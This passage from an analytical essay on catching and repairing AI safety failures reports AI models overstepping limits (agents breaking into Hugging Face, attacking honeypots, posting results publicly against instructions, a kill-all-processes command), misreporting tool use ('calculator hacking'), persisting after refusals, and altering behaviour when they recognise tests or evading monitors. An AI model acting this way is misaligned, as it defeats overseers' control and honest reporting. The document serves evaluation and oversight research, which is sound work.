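If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, about the rate of harmful answers in Goodfire's experiment with bad medical advice, an evaluation with 2,000 prompts and a perfect grader has about an 18 percent chance of detecting it (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). The evaluation will usually find nothing, even if everyone does their job. If the grader catches only half of the bad answers, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Yet a model that gives a million answers a day would show the behaviour about 100 times daily.

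Solving the formula for the rate gives the rule of three. If an evaluation finds nothing in n answers, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 2,000 clean answers, the behaviour could still occur in as many as 1 answer in 667. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean answers, or 60,000 if the grader misses half of the harmful ones. In general, the detection floor is about 3/(ns), where s is the share of harmful answers the grader catches.

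These figures assume that the trials are independent, but 2,000 answers may not be. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The rate of harmful answers therefore varies widely from request to request.

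A test's chance of finding a behaviour depends on how many different prompts it uses as well as how many answers it samples. Suppose a behaviour appears in a tenth of the answers to one prompt in 1,000 and never elsewhere, which makes 1 answer in 10,000 overall. If a team samples one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts, it has an 18 percent chance of detecting the behaviour. If it samples 100 answers to each of 20 prompts, it will almost certainly detect the behaviour if one of those prompts can trigger it, but there is only a 2 percent chance that the 20 include such a prompt. An investigator who reads "2,000 samples" in a test report should ask how many prompts there were.

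### Where to put the release threshold

So far, any flag has counted as a detection. Graders also flag harmless answers, so a release gate needs a threshold, and its position determines which kind of error is more common.

Suppose that a grader catches every bad answer but also flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. In a test of 2,000 answers, a harmless model gets about two flags. A harmful model, which shows the behaviour in 1 answer in 500, gets about six. Both numbers vary by chance from test to test, with these results:

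| Flags needed to block the release | Chance of blocking the harmless model | Chance of releasing the harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 14% | 15% |
| 6 | 2% | 45% |

No threshold makes both errors rare in a test of this size. With 20,000 answers, the two models would get about 20 and 60 flags, and a threshold of 40 would keep both errors below 1 percent. A quicker remedy is to have somebody read the flagged answers, since a handful takes only minutes.

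Developers can also correct a measured rate for the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula from medical testing to model graders. It uses the grader's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes. Both come from a set of answers that people have labelled. For the rate of a bad behaviour, the formula is:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

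If a grader with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 3 percent of answers, the estimated true rate is about 1.5 percent. If the specificity is actually 97 percent, the estimate drops to zero. For a rare behaviour, a small error in the specificity can therefore affect the estimate more than the model's behaviour does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small, which happens when the grader is little better than guessing.

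### Why several controls can miss the same thing

Developers run several controls partly because one may catch what another misses. If three controls each miss 20 percent of cases and fail independently, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that one case in ten is invisible to all three controls. Each control still misses 20 percent of cases overall, so it misses about 11 percent of the visible ones. All three miss the invisible 10 percent, plus about 0.1 percent of cases that are visible (0.9 × 0.11³). The joint miss rate is therefore about 10 percent, more than twelve times the rate for independent controls. A fourth control with the same blind spot would barely reduce it.

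Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compare seven methods on theoretical grounds and tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses.

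The problem is older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. A later study of code by twelve language models found the same pattern. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

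Model graders have this weakness too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence related to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on k, the number of graders, and φ, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

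Nine graders whose errors had a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate, and its best member was 71.8 percent accurate. With independent errors, the panel would have been about 94 percent accurate, and Kohli found that the shared difficulty of some items explained only 7 percent of that gap. People disagreed on many of the items, so the correlation may be different for plainly harmful answers, but it was just as strong in a separate test where the graders chose the better of two responses.

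Choosing a better grader doesn't remove the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one dataset of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. When one model graded another, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated grader and found that the two kinds also made mistakes in the same places.

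When several controls miss the same behaviour, they may share a fault, so a team should not conclude that each one was badly run. OpenAI's training and user trial shared a fault because both relied on users' approval. When controls share a fault, the most useful addition is one that works differently, such as a program that compares an agent's claims with the records of what it did, even if it is less accurate on average.

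### Replaying real conversations before release

The arithmetic so far takes p as given, but before a release nobody knows how often real users will encounter a behaviour. Test prompts are a poor guide, because developers often choose them to be difficult. OpenAI has tried to estimate the real rates by replaying past conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

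1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count the known kinds with model graders, and treat each rate as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

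The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with an attached file.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised set, with two errors in the comparison figures corrected later. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the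 study, correctly calls the predictions pre-registered, but the revised set came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Across three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the existing tests for 16.

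The assumption that the rate would stay the same as last time was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the first registered hypothesis failed. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed noticeably, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. These cases matter most for a release gate, although nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

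The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Even GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

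### What the simulation found and what it could miss

Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. This result comes from a later replay, so it shows that the control can work, not that it prevented anything. It is also only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI predicted that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, using 120,000 sessions in which employees worked with coding agents. Another model imitated the tools so that the unreleased agent would not act on live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than guess.

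OpenAI is unusually explicit about the study's detection floor, saying the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This is probably because most of the samples contained about 200,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and not at all 37 percent of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

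A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than one that somebody is already looking for before we can expect a search to find it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. To be almost certain of reaching ten appearances, a type has to average about 20, which means a rate of 0.00286 percent, or 1 in 35,000. When somebody is already looking for the type, one appearance is enough, and the rule of three gives a minimum rate of about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample.

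The method would miss some failures at any sample size. The simulation produces one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up as a user responds to the model. Old conversations can't show what people will do with a new tool. The method also depends on graders, several of which read the model's written reasoning to judge whether it is deceiving the user, and future models may reason less openly. One advantage is that GPT-5.2 was no more likely to label the replays as tests than it was to label real conversations as tests.

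Another problem with checking the forecasts is that the same graders, built on GPT-5, produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If the graders miss some kind of misbehaviour, they will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The results show that the simulation predicts what the graders will find in use, but not how much they miss. Measuring that requires people to read a sample of the replies that passed.

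It is also unclear whether the method would have caught the flattery of April 2025. The 20 categories include emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy, so detection would have depended on the open-ended search. For emotional reliance, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 32.1.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations. They note that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size, which again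 follows from the rule of three.

Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, their average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Testing with WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were two or three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, than in the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they would give an outside evaluator little evidence for clearing a coding agent.

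### Forecasting behaviours too rare to sample

For behaviours below the floor of any affordable sample, researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that has failed to produce one may have a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and the difference matters once millions of people use the model. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n different prompts is:

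1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the detection formula with a separate rate for each prompt and a perfect grader. A few prompts with high probabilities often account for most of the risk, so the method concentrates on them. The researchers rescale the probabilities, fit a straight line to the ten highest against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

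When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of their misuse tests. Their method underestimated the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but only a stand-in for all the ways of giving dangerous instructions. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and the researchers checked its forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of test prompts.

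Angell and colleagues use a different technique, called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and give each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the altered copy

Averaging the weights over all answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. The weights correct for the kind of exaggeration that Goodfire's amplification leaves in its rates. With 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request. They found that rewording a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

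The rate also depends on which prompts it covers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 queries. Their prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, and they caution that the results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often users would see the behaviour. A developer could not use such a figure to show that a release test had enough power.

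### Checking a grader as a factory checks a gauge

All these calculations need a value for the grader's sensitivity. Manufacturers get one through a routine called measurement system analysis, and the car industry's trade group publishes a manual on it. *Gauge R & R studies*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, lists what to check, including bias, drift, repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how much the results vary when the same person measures the same part again, and reproducibility is how much they vary between people.

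Pass/fail inspections have a separate study, which estimates each inspector's probability of missing a bad part and of rejecting a good one. Quality Training Portal, a site for quality engineers, recommends using at least 20 parts, some of them known to be bad, and having two or more inspectors check each part at least twice without knowing which parts are bad.

A team could do the same with a model grader, using answers that people have labelled and treating different models or prompts as different inspectors. But it would need more than 20 examples. A grader that catches all of 10 known bad answers could still miss up to 26 percent of bad answers in general. It would have to catch all of 100 known bad answers to bring that upper bound down to about 3 percent.

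Published checks of graders often focus on consistency. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had one grader score 200 examples per task ten times. The average scores were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they varied by about as much as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also tests whether a grader changes its verdict when two answers swap places, prefers longer answers, or makes the same errors as other graders.

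Some of the borrowed statistics can mislead. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly proposes checking that a grader is consistent before comparing it with people. One of its measures is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, and the paper treats a low share as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to grade. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects that the share also depends on the answers in the test. Suppose a grader's errors have a variance of 1. If the answers' true quality has a variance of 4, the share is 80 percent, but if the answers are more alike, with a variance of 1, the same grader gets 50 percent. Factories avoid this problem by choosing parts from the whole range that the process produces.

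Sensitivity matters more than consistency in an escape-point investigation, because a grader can miss the same defect every time. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their own company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated release check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations. Zhang, Wang and Lei calculate from this that the check's sensitivity was at most 13 percent.

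In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model grader's notes described 114 defects in order confirmation or the contents of the shopping cart. But the grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The release check did not use these scores, because the developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Testing more conversations would not have helped, since the check's sensitivity to these defects was zero by design. An audit of the grader alone would have missed this, so a team should insert known bad conversations at the start of the process and see whether the check blocks the release at the end.

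### A criterion to fix in advance

With these tools, a team can replace the vague phrase "should have caught it" with something that others can check. Before testing a model, the developer would write down three things for each control:

- its scope, meaning the behaviour it looks for and the kinds of conversation it covers;
- its detection power, for example a 95 percent chance of detecting the behaviour at a rate of 1 in 1,000;
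- the evidence for that power, including the number of different prompts, the grader's measured errors and the threshold for blocking a release.

A control should have caught a behaviour if its stated scope included that behaviour and its stated detection power was high enough to detect it at the rate at which it occurred. The escape point is whichever of these controls is closest to the cause. If no control qualifies, the finding is that a control is missing, and the team decides where to put one. This is a proposal and not part of Ford's method. Each control's scope and detection power must be stated before the incident, because once people know what went wrong, almost any test looks as if it should have found it.

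By this criterion, we can't say that the 2,000-prompt evaluation from the start of this section should have caught the behaviour. The evaluation's floor was about 1 in 667, and the behaviour occurs only once in 10,000 answers. Had it occurred once in 100 answers, the chance of missing it would have been about two in a billion. Investigators could then rule out bad luck and look for a fault in the grader, the prompts or the way somebody ran the test.

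The GPT-4o update had no launch test for sycophancy, so the finding is a missing control at offline evaluation. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, by contrast, was a tracked category, and its real rate of 35 per 100,000 was about 70 times the stated floor. If OpenAI had relied on the revised forecast to release the model, deployment simulation would have been the escape point, and the repair would have been to make the simulated software match the real software.

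A single miss is harder to interpret when the stated power is moderate. A control with an 80 percent chance of detection will miss one time in five even when it works as designed, so the team should compare the control's detection rate over many incidents or planted defects with its stated power. If the two match, the control needs more prompts or a better grader, but the team doesn't need to look for a mistake.

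Developers could also abuse the criterion by promising very little. A company whose tests have a narrow scope and no stated power would never have an escape point, only missing controls. But anyone deciding whether to trust the model could see from the company's statements, before any incident, how little the tests covered.

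## Does repairing the control keep the behaviour from returning?

In D6, a team has to show that a repaired control works, as well as put it in place. Eaton could have tested its microscope check by grinding a few valves too hot on purpose and seeing whether the technicians rejected them. For an AI model, an adaptation of D6 would require four kinds of evidence:

- a replay of the original failure, to see whether the control now flags what it missed;
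- tests on held-out variants, which are similar failures that nobody used in designing the repair;
- a false-alarm rate, measured on ordinary use;
- follow-up after the repair, to see whether the behaviour still gets through.

If the team tests the repaired control on the saved record of the incident, the behaviour is certain to be present. Running the model again in a copy of the original situation also lets the team see how the model responds when the control steps in, but the model may not misbehave the second time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. At that rate, an unrepaired model would still have about a 10 percent chance of completing ten runs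 without incident. A team would need 13 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the bad sessions but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. People who see about eleven false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing them all, and the repair then fails even though the monitor still flags most of the bad sessions.

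### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a repair that included several of these steps, though it doesn't use 8D terms. OpenAI had trained an unreleased model to work alone for very long periods. It allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

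The model was more persistent than its predecessors, which stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their closed environment. This one often looked for a way to continue. In one case, it was instructed to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website because the benchmark's rules required it. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been set.

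OpenAI says its safeguards were a poor fit because many safety controls judge one action at a time, and each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Evaluations meant for models that work in shorter stretches can also miss such behaviour. By the criterion proposed in the previous section, the likely finding is a missing control at offline evaluation, because the tests apparently did not cover runs of this length. OpenAI did not name an escape point, so this is a reconstruction. Limiting access worked better because it let the company find the problem before many people had the model. It did not contain all the effects, however, since other participants in the benchmark had seen the public post and six later record entries built on it.

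OpenAI paused access as containment, then made four changes. It built evaluations from the failures it had observed. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and found that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

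To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is limited evidence that the repair helped. The set was small, and OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of each environment. OpenAI published no rates, so the improvement could have been from two catches in ten to five, or to nine. Its severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. A team should decide before the replay whether it is rating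 what happened or what the model tried to do.

The follow-up shares a weakness with deployment simulation. The new monitor is presumably one of the main ways OpenAI would learn of a circumvention, so any it missed would not appear in the record. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment could undo part of the repair, so the team should rerun the replay every time, but OpenAI did not report doing that.

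### Does the repair cover more than one incident?

A test built from an incident may catch only a repeat of that incident. For example, a filter for the word "goblin" would not have caught the next word the model overused.

The most useful evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026. The card includes a test that OpenAI developed after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In the test, the model attempts extremely hard cybersecurity problems while the surrounding systems contain a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The table compares the results with those of other tests in the card. The first four rows give the share of runs in which the model misbehaved, at maximum reasoning effort where the card specifies it.

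| Test | Link to the July incident | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | Developed after it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | Draws on observations from it | 52% | 0% |
| Persisting after an automatic safety reviewer has refused an action | None stated | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | None stated | 64% | 19% |
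| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, without a policy on when to ask the user | None stated | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding tasks | None stated | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every test, but it improved most on the two tests closest to the incident. The repair may have fitted the incident too closely, or those tests may have involved a more blatant kind of misbehaviour, which training can remove more easily. The third row somewhat supports the second explanation, because Astra scored zero there too and OpenAI built that test after training had ended.

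A test from outside the company is less reassuring. AISI based it on other recent cases, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12 percent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

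So a model with a perfect score on one incident's test misbehaved in about one run in eight on a test derived from similar incidents. The summary has no figure for Sol, so Astra may still have improved a great deal. But the zero on the honeypot test does not establish a general result. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted services and unusually difficult problems, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

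A team with several recorded incidents can measure how far a repaired control generalises. It designs the control using all the incidents but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each incident. If the control catches the incidents it was designed from but misses the ones left out, it is too narrow. With five or six incidents the estimate would be rough, but still more informative than retesting the control on the incidents used to design it.

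### Tests that are also used for training

When developers train a model on its past failures, tests built from those failures stop being independent evidence. Suppose ten equally common situations bring out a behaviour, and a team knows three of them from incidents. The team trains the model on those three until the failures stop, but the training has no effect on the other seven. The failure rate on the test built from those incidents falls to zero, while the rate in use falls by only 30 percent.

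A score can become misleading even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, and tests each version 200 times. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is about 30 percent. If the team releases that version because of its score, users get a model that is no better than the other 19.

In its July account, OpenAI reported that improving on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging because it suggests the scores reflected how the model behaves outside the tests. But OpenAI did not say how it measured safety in use, or whether it had also used the same incidents for training.

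OpenAI was more specific about Astra, but only in a revision to the system card six days after publication. After training was complete, OpenAI built the tests on refused actions and on warnings. It had not created training tasks to imitate the honeypot, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The honeypot test was meant to show whether the effect of that training carried over. Outsiders need this kind of detail to interpret a score.

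The usual remedy is to keep separate training and test sets. The team has to divide the incidents themselves, not just the prompts. If it writes 100 variants of one incident, trains on 80 and tests on the other 20, the model may pass only because it has learned that one situation. With jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, a clean division is fairly easy because attacking programs can produce any number of examples. In each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

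Serious incidents are much scarcer. A company with only four has to decide whether each one is more useful for training or for testing. It could train on its own incidents and have an outside body build tests from incidents elsewhere, much as AISI did. That would also prevent the people who designed the repair from choosing how it is tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, unlike a valve, which is just as brittle under the microscope as in an engine. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Because of it, a repaired control could pass every check and still miss the behaviour when the model is in use.

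Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, with ties counted as half. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the scores don't measure how often they consider this unprompted, or whether it affects their behaviour.

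Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they may be under evaluation. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

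A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. Using interpretability tools on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape something the model chose to do in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

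The evidence on that effect is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the same forum, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment using a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two other studies. Knecht and colleagues found, by contrast, that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

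These findings may all be correct for the models tested. The added line had little effect on Fable 5.1 but a strong effect on its successor, so a developer can't assume that a result for one version applies to the next.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the environment is real. Astra often considered this possibility in AISI's simulated challenges, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The 12 percent figure would overstate the danger if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were simulated. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do, so a model's belief that it is in a test is not a good reason to discount its behaviour.

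### Making the tests harder to recognise

One reply is to use realistic inputs. Deployment simulation does this by starting from real conversations. OpenAI used a version of it to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent.

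OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had voiced such awareness. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on the full set. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still could.

A developer can measure the effect more directly by running the same test with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did, and publishing both rates. Someone with access to the model's internals can also try to remove the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the model to have this habit, the method is less certain to work on one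 that picked it up in ordinary training.

Models can also come across a test that has been in use for a while, and rotating the tests helps with this. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a public web-search test leaked onto the web, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and obtained the answers. A private test based on an incident is less exposed, but models become familiar with it if developers keep reusing it in training.

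A useful rotation of tests changes the situation as well as the wording and other details. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The company explained that the set consisted of many similar variants of just three scenarios, and that it expected the model to be aware of the test even when it didn't mention it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The method of Li and colleagues also measures how recognisable each test is, so developers could use it to drop the most obvious ones.

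The drawback of rotation is that scores from different tests can't be compared. A developer can deal with this by running at least one model on both the old test and the new one. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the card. Even after the old test has lost most of its value as evidence about anything else, it is still worth keeping to check that the original failure hasn't come back.

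### When the fix for the cause is uncertain

Reviewing the escape point again in D5 matters more for an AI model than for a valve. Ford could test its fix on actual valves, but a developer who retrains a model usually has much weaker evidence that the cause is gone, so the developer has to rely more on the control to catch the behaviour if it returns.

How much more depends on the rate at which the model still attempts the behaviour, p, and the control's sensitivity, s:

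rate of harm in use = p × (1 − s)

Suppose a model misbehaved in 1 session in 1,000 before the fix, and the developer will accept 1 in 100,000. If retraining has cut attempts to misbehave to a tenth of the earlier rate, the control has to catch 90 percent of them. If retraining has done nothing, the control has to catch 99 percent. If the developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the control has to catch about 98 percent for the expected rate to be acceptable, almost as many as if the developer knew retraining had failed.

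Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing access but argues that its July repair left the central problem in place. He doubts that the model had simply forgotten its instructions, and thinks it was putting the task ahead of them. If so, better memory would help only a little, and the monitor would provide most of the protection. OpenAI's evidence doesn't rule this out, because the company reported how the safeguards performed in the replay but not the rate of attempts before and after retraining. Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI didn't reflect on why its earlier controls had missed the behaviour. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI did discuss controls that judge single actions, but he is right that it didn't explain how it would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated.

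Relying on the monitor is risky because a new model can make it less effective. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions. It found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm from misalignment and the monitor as an additional layer. But evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret the tests that support OpenAI's confidence in that alignment.

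A control validated on one AI model may be less sensitive on the next, so the team should repeat the validation for every new model, even if the control hasn't changed.

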